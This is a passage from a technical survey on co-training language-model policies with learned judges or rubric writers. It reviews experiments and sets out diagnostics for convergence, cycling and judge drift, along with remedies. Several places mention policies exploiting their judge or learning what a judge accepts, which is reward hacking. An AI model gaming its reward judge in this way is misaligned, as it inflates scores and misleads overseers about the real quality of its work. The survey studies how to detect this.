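Li and colleagues kept the judge frozen in every run, so their experiments don't test what happens when it learns too. They changed the other parts and measured the policy's average score on 12 benchmarks.

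| Setting | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 69.3% |
| Rubric writer trained first, then frozen | 68.0% to 68.3% |
| Untrained rubric writer | 67.5% |
| Pairs built without assuming that newer is better | 68.6% |
| No format reward | 66.9% |
| No format reward, and credit only for ranking the pair correctly | 69.5% |
| Judges of other sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | 66.5% to 69.0% |
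| A strong frozen reward model instead of rubrics | 59.7% |

Rubrics clearly did better than the frozen reward model, which produced the worst policy even though it had by far the highest accuracy on a standard benchmark for judges. The evidence for training the rubric writer together with the policy is weaker. Joint training added 1.8 points over an untrained writer, but changing the size of the judge moved the score by more than that. In the run that scored 69.5%, only 23% of the rubrics had a valid format by the end, so the average score doesn't seem to depend much on rubric quality.

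The trained rubrics also rely on the model's own answers. For a question about the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, one criterion carries 80% of the score and states that the answer is 144. The small judge then only has to look for that number. Like other methods that commit to an answer before grading, this one fails when the answer is wrong. Correct responses then lose most of their score, and a policy that shares the rubric writer's weights is likely to make the same mistake.

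### Criteria trained to separate answers

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, train the rubric writer as a kind of opponent. The policy and the rubric writer are two small sets of added weights on the same model, and both update at every step. The rubric writer's reward has four equal parts:

- how widely its rubric spreads the scores of the policy's answers;
- how different its criteria are from one another;
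- how closely the rubric resembles a reference rubric;
- how much the policy's answers improve, by the reference rubric, after the policy revises them using the new one.

The first two parts keep the rubric informative as the policy changes, but they don't favour criteria that measure quality. If all four answers are accurate and two of them use bullet points, a criterion about bullet points gives the largest possible spread in scores, while one about accuracy gives none. The reference rubrics, which people prepared in advance, tie the criteria to the purpose of the task.

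Ding and colleagues also tested a version without reference rubrics, which uses the generated rubric itself to measure the improvement after revision. They trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and tested it on two medical benchmarks, a chat benchmark (MT-Bench, scored out of 10), and a test of following detailed instructions (FollowBench).

| | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench |
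|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.5% | 56.0% | 7.82 | 47.8% |
| After imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 45.7% | 7.50 | 38.8% |
| Co-trained with reference rubrics | 36.6% | 60.5% | 7.74 | 53.9% |
| Co-trained without them | 34.0% | 41.7% | 6.55 | 34.5% |

Without reference rubrics, the model kept most of its gain on HealthBench, which supplied the training questions. On the other three benchmarks, it scored below both the original model and the starting point for co-training, a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but the losses are large and appear on all three benchmarks.

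They call this version fully self-supervised and free of any external supervision, but it starts by imitating answers from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, and uses another large model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to decide whether each answer meets each criterion throughout training. DeepSeek-V3.2 also graded the final tests, so part of the HealthBench gain may come from the policy learning what that judge accepts. Every run used the same judge, so the results don't show whether the gain would survive with a judge no stronger than the policy.

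## Telling convergence, cycling and drift apart in a running system

The number developers see most often during co-training is the judge's average score for the policy's answers. If the judge is frozen, a rise in this score at least means the policy has become better at producing answers the judge scores highly. If the judge is learning too, the score can also rise because the judge has started giving higher scores to answers of the same quality.

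Let $r_t(\pi)$ be the average score that the judge from round $t$ gives to answers from policy $\pi$. The change in the reward curve from one round to the next is

$$r_{t+1}(\pi_{t+1}) - r_t(\pi_t) = \underbrace{r_{t+1}(\pi_{t+1}) - r_{t+1}(\pi_t)}_{\text{change in the policy}} + \underbrace{r_{t+1}(\pi_t) - r_t(\pi_t)}_{\text{change in the judge}}.$$

Suppose the average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.70 in one round, and the new judge gives the previous round's answers an average of 0.72. The new judge scores those answers 0.12 higher than the old judge did, and it scores the policy's new answers 0.02 lower than the previous ones.

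A flat curve is just as ambiguous. In self-play, a policy's win rate against itself is 50% at every step, whether it is improving, cycling or getting worse. For this reason, Cartlidge and Bullock call plots of success against current opponents "effectively meaningless" in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (2004), their study of populations that evolve against each other.

### Four measurements

These quantities separate the possible causes:

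- True quality is the policy's score on a held-out check that neither the policy nor the judge trains on.
- Agreement is how closely the judge's ranking of answers matches the ranking from that check.
- Policy entropy, $-\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log \pi(y \mid x)$ averaged over prompts, measures how varied the policy's answers are. It is zero if the policy always gives the same answer to a prompt.
- Rescored old answers are a stored set that each new judge scores again. Any change in their scores comes from the judge.

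### A toy loop with exact values

Sarr's toy loop, described in a personal research post from May 2026, is small enough that quality, agreement and entropy can be computed exactly. An answer is a sequence of four tokens from a vocabulary of eight, so there are $8^4 = 4{,}096$ possible answers, each with a fixed true quality. The policy and the judge are small neural networks, and after pretraining the judge's scores partly reflect true quality. Sarr measured agreement as a rank correlation, which is 1 if the judge ranks answers perfectly and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to quality.

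In the baseline, the judge learned from the policy's answers after every policy update. True quality rose in the first round and then barely moved. By the third round, the policy was writing nearly the same answer every time. The judge's agreement with true quality fell, yet its average score for the policy kept rising until the end of the run. Since the policy had almost stopped changing, most of the later rise probably came from changes in the judge. The policy had converged on a mediocre answer while the judge's score drifted away from true quality.

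| Condition | True quality | Judge's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen judge | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Average of several judges | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Judge reset at intervals | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| Judge updated once per ten policy updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| The same, with correction from held-out labels | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Judge corrected by an oracle | 2.21 | 0.99 |

With the judge frozen, agreement stayed at 0.72, but quality was only 0.02 higher than in the baseline, so the judge's loss of agreement can't by itself explain the poor result. A developer who tracked only agreement would have rated the frozen-judge run as highly as the best practical one.

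The run with slower updates differs from the baseline only in how often the judge learns, and its quality was 0.32 higher. Its policy also kept varying its answers for longer, which Sarr thinks gave it time to find better ones. This fits the earlier argument that a judge learning from the policy's own output should change slowly. However, part of the gain may come from avoiding unlucky runs. One of the five baseline runs got stuck at a much worse answer and lowered the mean. Averaging several judges removed that outlier and raised the mean to 1.75 without improving the best runs, so about half of the gain from slower updates could also come from avoiding such runs.

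With the judge already learning slowly, adding the held-out labels raised quality by another 0.07 in the best of several settings that Sarr tried. The oracle condition, which trains the judge with direct access to true quality, shows that the policy network could reach at least 2.21, so the baseline's plateau was not a limit of the policy. No real project has such an oracle. The toy also has no prompts or language, so its numbers don't predict how much slower updates would help a language model.

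### Estimating true quality for text

Developers have to estimate these quantities from samples, because nobody can list every answer a language model might write. With 500 held-out problems and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 2 points, so a 2-point fall between checkpoints could be chance.

If no exact check exists, a stronger judge can be used instead. In *Rubric Dropout*, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family graded the same held-out answers every 20 steps. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token, too expensive for training but affordable for occasional checks. In the medical run, the gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points.

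Divergence between the curves is a better warning sign than the size of the gap. A judge that is always 10 points too generous raises its own curve by 10 points but can't make the other curve fall. This assumes that each judge's bias is constant. A co-trained judge's bias changes, so developers also need the rescored old answers. The stronger judge's errors can also change as the policy starts to write new kinds of answers.

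The measured gain also depends on how the policy's answers are decoded. In one setting of *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, 50 training steps raised accuracy on held-out problems by 23 points when answers were sampled at random, but by only 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error, under greedy decoding. Most of the gain was therefore sharpening, meaning that the policy became more likely to sample answers it already favored. A developer who will deploy the model with greedy decoding should test it that way.

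The held-out prompts should also differ from those used in training. In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies in a loop with a learned judge and tested them in a city the loop never used. They separated the difference between the gain measured in the loop and the gain in the new city into two parts. Judge error is the judge's mistake on the loop's own data, and the transfer gap is the part of a real gain that does not carry over to new conditions.

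In one set of runs, the policies' driving scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.05 on the loop's own evaluation data but fell by 0.08 to 0.11 in a new city. Even a judge with no errors on the loop's data would have approved 8 of these 15 policies, so high agreement on familiar prompts is not enough.

### Tracking the judge

Agreement should be measured on both a fixed test set, which shows whether the judge has forgotten anything, and a fresh sample of the policy's answers, which shows whether the judge is right about what the policy writes now. *J-Zero* (2026) reports the first test for a judge that adapts to its policy. The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a standard benchmark for reward models, rose from 92.6% to 94.0% over the run, which is good evidence that co-training did not damage its general ability. The second test is also necessary because Hong and colleagues' frozen and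 updated judges had nearly equal benchmark accuracy, but the policies trained with them scored 28 points apart.

A judge can also become less decisive without becoming less accurate on the pairs it does decide. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model to write moral arguments, using the same model as the judge as it changed. On pairs of arguments that the judge could decide both before and after training, it agreed with human ratings 82% of the time at both points. But the share of pairs it left undecided rose from 34% to 47%, mostly because its verdict changed with the order of the arguments.

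It helps to have human labels for the rescored answers. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) keeps a fixed set of labelled answers, called anchors, and has the current judge rescore one of them at regular intervals. If an alarm about falling quality coincides with a shift in the anchor scores, Li's rule attributes the problem to the judge. When Li replaced the judge with a newer version from the same model family, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system under test.

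Frequent checks create false alarms unless the statistical test accounts for them. Li found that the common practice of running an ordinary significance test after every new score raised an alarm in 75% of cases where nothing had changed. Li's own test limits the overall false-alarm rate no matter how often developers check.

Li's method is for monitoring products, where the judge isn't supposed to change. Co-training updates the judge deliberately, so developers need to know whether its scores on the anchors are moving towards the human labels or away from them. They should also add labelled answers from each round, because they can learn little from the first round's anchors about new kinds of answers that the policy produces later.

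Entropy is the easiest of the four to estimate, as the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over sampled answers. Long answers have higher totals, so developers should divide by the number of tokens when answer length changes. A fall in entropy is normal while quality is rising. If quality has stalled, low entropy suggests the policy has stopped exploring.

### Checking whether a flat run has settled

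For a discriminator and a policy that share one objective $V$, game theory provides a direct measure of how far the pair is from equilibrium. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, proposed using this measure, the duality gap, because a GAN's loss curves don't show its progress:

$$\mathrm{DG}(\theta,\phi) = \max_{\phi'} V(\theta,\phi') - \min_{\theta'} V(\theta',\phi).$$

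The duality gap is the total the two learners could gain if each switched to its best response while the other stayed fixed. It is zero at an equilibrium and stays positive while the pair cycles around one. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) points out that computing the gap exactly is intractable for neural networks. A developer can estimate it from below by training a copy of each learner against a frozen copy of the other and adding the two improvements.

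A reward model and its policy have different objectives, but the same test works if the developer looks at each model's improvement separately. As a precaution, the developer can start the policy's copy from the original supervised model, because a policy that always writes the same answer has no other answers to compare it with and may not improve even when much better ones exist.

### Playing checkpoints against each other

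Quality that goes up and down may be a sign of cycling or just noise. Cartlidge and Bullock define cycling as repeatedly entering similar states in a similar order. To look for cycling, developers can save checkpoints during the run and play each one against its predecessors.

The policy with three answer styles from the section on cyclic preferences, for example, completes a cycle in about 22 steps near the equilibrium. It beats its checkpoints from up to 11 steps earlier and loses to those from 11 to 22 steps earlier, and the pattern repeats for older checkpoints. In a grid of all the results, this produces diagonal stripes.

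Real grids are rarely this clear. Cartlidge and Bullock found regular stripes in none of 22 published grids and an irregular patchwork in ten. In simulations, they produced similar patchworks both from irregular cycling and from random changes without selection. They therefore recommend also recording behaviour directly. For a language model, this could mean logging answer length, use of lists and refusal rate, then checking whether the same sequence of changes recurs.

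Matches between policies should all use the same saved judge, which should see each pair of answers in both orders. If the judge scores each answer separately, comparing average scores always produces a ranking, so it can't reveal a cycle. In that case, developers can play saved policies against saved judges. *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (Olsson, Bhupatiraju et al., 2018) did this with 20 checkpoints from one GAN run, and the ratings tracked progress about as well as a standard image-quality score. But the ratings are only relative, and a generator that produces little variety can still do well.

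### Separating ratings from cycles

Ordinary ratings, such as the Elo ratings used in chess, assume that strength fits a single scale. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, show how to split tournament results into a part that ratings explain and a cyclic part. Let $A_{ij}$ be checkpoint $i$'s win rate against checkpoint $j$ minus one-half, with $A_{ii} = 0$. With $n$ checkpoints,

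$$r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j A_{ij}, \qquad A_{ij} = \underbrace{(r_i - r_j)}_{\text{rating part}} + \underbrace{C_{ij}}_{\text{cyclic part}}.$$

In an invented example, a run saves checkpoints A, B and C in that order. A wins 30% of its comparisons with B, B wins 30% against C, and A wins 60% against C. The ratings are $-0.033$ for A, 0 for B and $+0.033$ for C.

| Match | Win rate minus one-half | Rating part | Cyclic part |
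|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | −0.2 | −0.033 | −0.167 |
| B against C | −0.2 | −0.033 | −0.167 |
| A against C | +0.1 | −0.067 | +0.167 |

The cyclic component accounts for 93% of the pattern's sum of squares. Each checkpoint beats the one before it, but the latest loses to the first, so a developer who compared only consecutive checkpoints would mistakenly see steady progress.

Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle among three Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat another in 70% of games, the second version beat a program called Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three match-ups.

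The cyclic share can mislead when all the differences are small. As *The Network HHD* (2020) explains, three players who each beat the next 51% of the time form a cycle, although a tournament with a clear ranking can have a much larger cyclic part. Noise can also inflate the share. Twenty checkpoints have 190 match-ups, but ratings can account for only 19 independent differences. If all 20 are equally good, as in a run that has converged, about 90% of the random variation will look cyclic. Developers should compare the size of the cyclic part with its sampling error. With 100 independent comparisons per pair, that error is about 0.03 in the three-checkpoint example, well below the cyclic part of 0.167.

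The calculation needs another adjustment when win rates are lopsided. Suppose a Bradley-Terry model fits three policies perfectly, with win rates of 88% between neighbours in the ranking and 98% between the best and the worst. There is no cycle, but subtracting one-half from these rates gives a cyclic part of 0.09. Balduzzi and colleagues avoid this by using log-odds, for which the cyclic part is exactly zero when a Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly. In the example of A, B and C, log-odds give a cyclic share of 92%, so the conclusion doesn't change.

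A policy can improve even if some of its checkpoints beat one another in a cycle. *ShuttleArena* (2026) trained simulated badminton players by self-play, and later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, but the results did not form a perfect ranking. Training is cycling only if the policy also returns to earlier behaviour.

### Choosing a first remedy

| Measurements | Diagnosis | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
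| True quality levels off at a good value, and neither learner improves when trained alone | Convergence to a good fixed point | Stop training |
| All curves are flat, but true quality is poor | Convergence to a bad fixed point | Restart the policy from the supervised model and label more varied answers |
| The judge's score rises, true quality does not, and old answers score higher too | Drift, mainly from changes in the judge | Restore an earlier judge, update it less often and add outside labels |
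| The judge's score rises and true quality falls, while old answers score the same | Drift, mainly from the policy exploiting the judge | Restore an earlier policy, label its newest answers and retrain the judge |
| The cyclic part is well above the noise, and behaviour repeats | Cycling | Keep old answers in the judge's training data and limit the size of policy updates |
| True quality rises on training prompts but not on new ones | Gains that do not transfer | Train on a wider range of prompts |

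Restoring an earlier version requires a rule for when to do so. Huang and colleagues keep a new policy only if a statistical test on the outside check confirms that it is better than the old one. On 76 pairs of driving policies whose true difference they knew, the test accepted 11 of the 12 new policies that were better and none of the 59 that were worse. They fix the test cases before each round of training and hide them from the training process, so the policy can't adapt to them. A developer who keeps using the same small held-out set to choose checkpoints will gradually select policies that happen to do well on it.

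### What stays hidden without a trusted check

Without a trusted measure of quality, developers can still detect cycling, changes in the judge and a loss of variety, but they can't detect drift or tell a good fixed point from a bad one. In the opening section's example of a bad fixed point, the policy writes almost nothing but style A. The rewards, entropy, rescored answers and tournament results would look almost the same if A were the better style.

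A policy can become more consistent while becoming less accurate, so consistency is a poor substitute for a trusted check. In the experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, training reduced how often the policy changed its verdict on a moral dilemma when the options swapped places, from 14.3% to 6.6%. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables, which have known answers, fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

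Comparing verdicts from different judges can expose some errors, because if two verdicts contradict each other, at least one is wrong. But judges that agree may share a mistake, as in Zhou's hidden-anchor audit. Having people or a reliable test check even a few answers provides information that the loop lacks. With 100 checked answers per checkpoint, a developer would probably notice accuracy falling from 60% to 40%, but could easily miss a fall of 3 points.
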